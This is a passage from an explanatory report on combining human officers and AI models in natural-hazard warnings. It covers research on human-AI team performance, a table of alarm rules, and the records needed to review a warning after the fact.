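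In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Most of the tasks had nothing to do with natural hazards, but the results suggest that an observatory shouldn't assume that adding a person to a model, or a model to a person, improves performance.

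The result also depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a model and an officer make independent errors:

| Who can raise the alarm | Hit rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80% | 5% |
| Officer alone | 60% | 2% |
| Only both together | 48% | 0.1% |
| Either one | 92% | 6.9% |

Requiring the officer and the model to agree suits an evacuation that would empty a town, while letting either one act alone suits closing a footpath. In practice their errors overlap, because both judgments are based on the same tremor. If the officer always follows the model, every combination gives the same result as the model alone, so the officer's independence is worth protecting even when the model is usually better.

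Volcanology has little comparable evidence. The Whakaari panel and the model diverged after the 2019 eruption, but one episode can't show which to trust.

### Records for a later review

A reviewer needs seven kinds of record to reconstruct a warning, or the lack of one.

| Record | What to keep | A case in which it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Raw data, gaps, and every step that cleaned the data | Staff replayed Japan's October 2026 earthquake that night |
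| Model version | Code, parameters, settings and date of each change | An update disabled Japan's 700 km rule unnoticed |
| Output | Every score, including those below the threshold | Google's low estimate in Türkiye |
| Threshold | The value in force, who chose it, and the guidance as worded then | A note beside the Ontake criteria, deleted after the eruption |
| Decision | What staff did and why, including a decision to do nothing | Ontake stayed at Level 1 |
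| Time | When data arrived, and when staff decided and sent each message | The dispute over warnings for Wayanad |
| Person | Who decided, and what information they had | Pilots' undocumented briefings at Whakaari |

Thorossian recommends that software clean the data the same way every time and log each step, so that an engineer can trace a failure to the data or to the model. The dates of changes matter as much, but in its three announcements on the day of the false warning, the agency didn't say when the 700 km rule had stopped working or whether other alerts had been affected.

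The Whakaari model calculates 706 features every ten minutes, and storing them all at eight bytes each would take only about 300 megabytes a year. Getting people to write down their reasons during a crisis is harder, and some may worry that a court will use the notes against them. But notes can also protect their writers, as an email from staff to outside professors did in the Ontake case.
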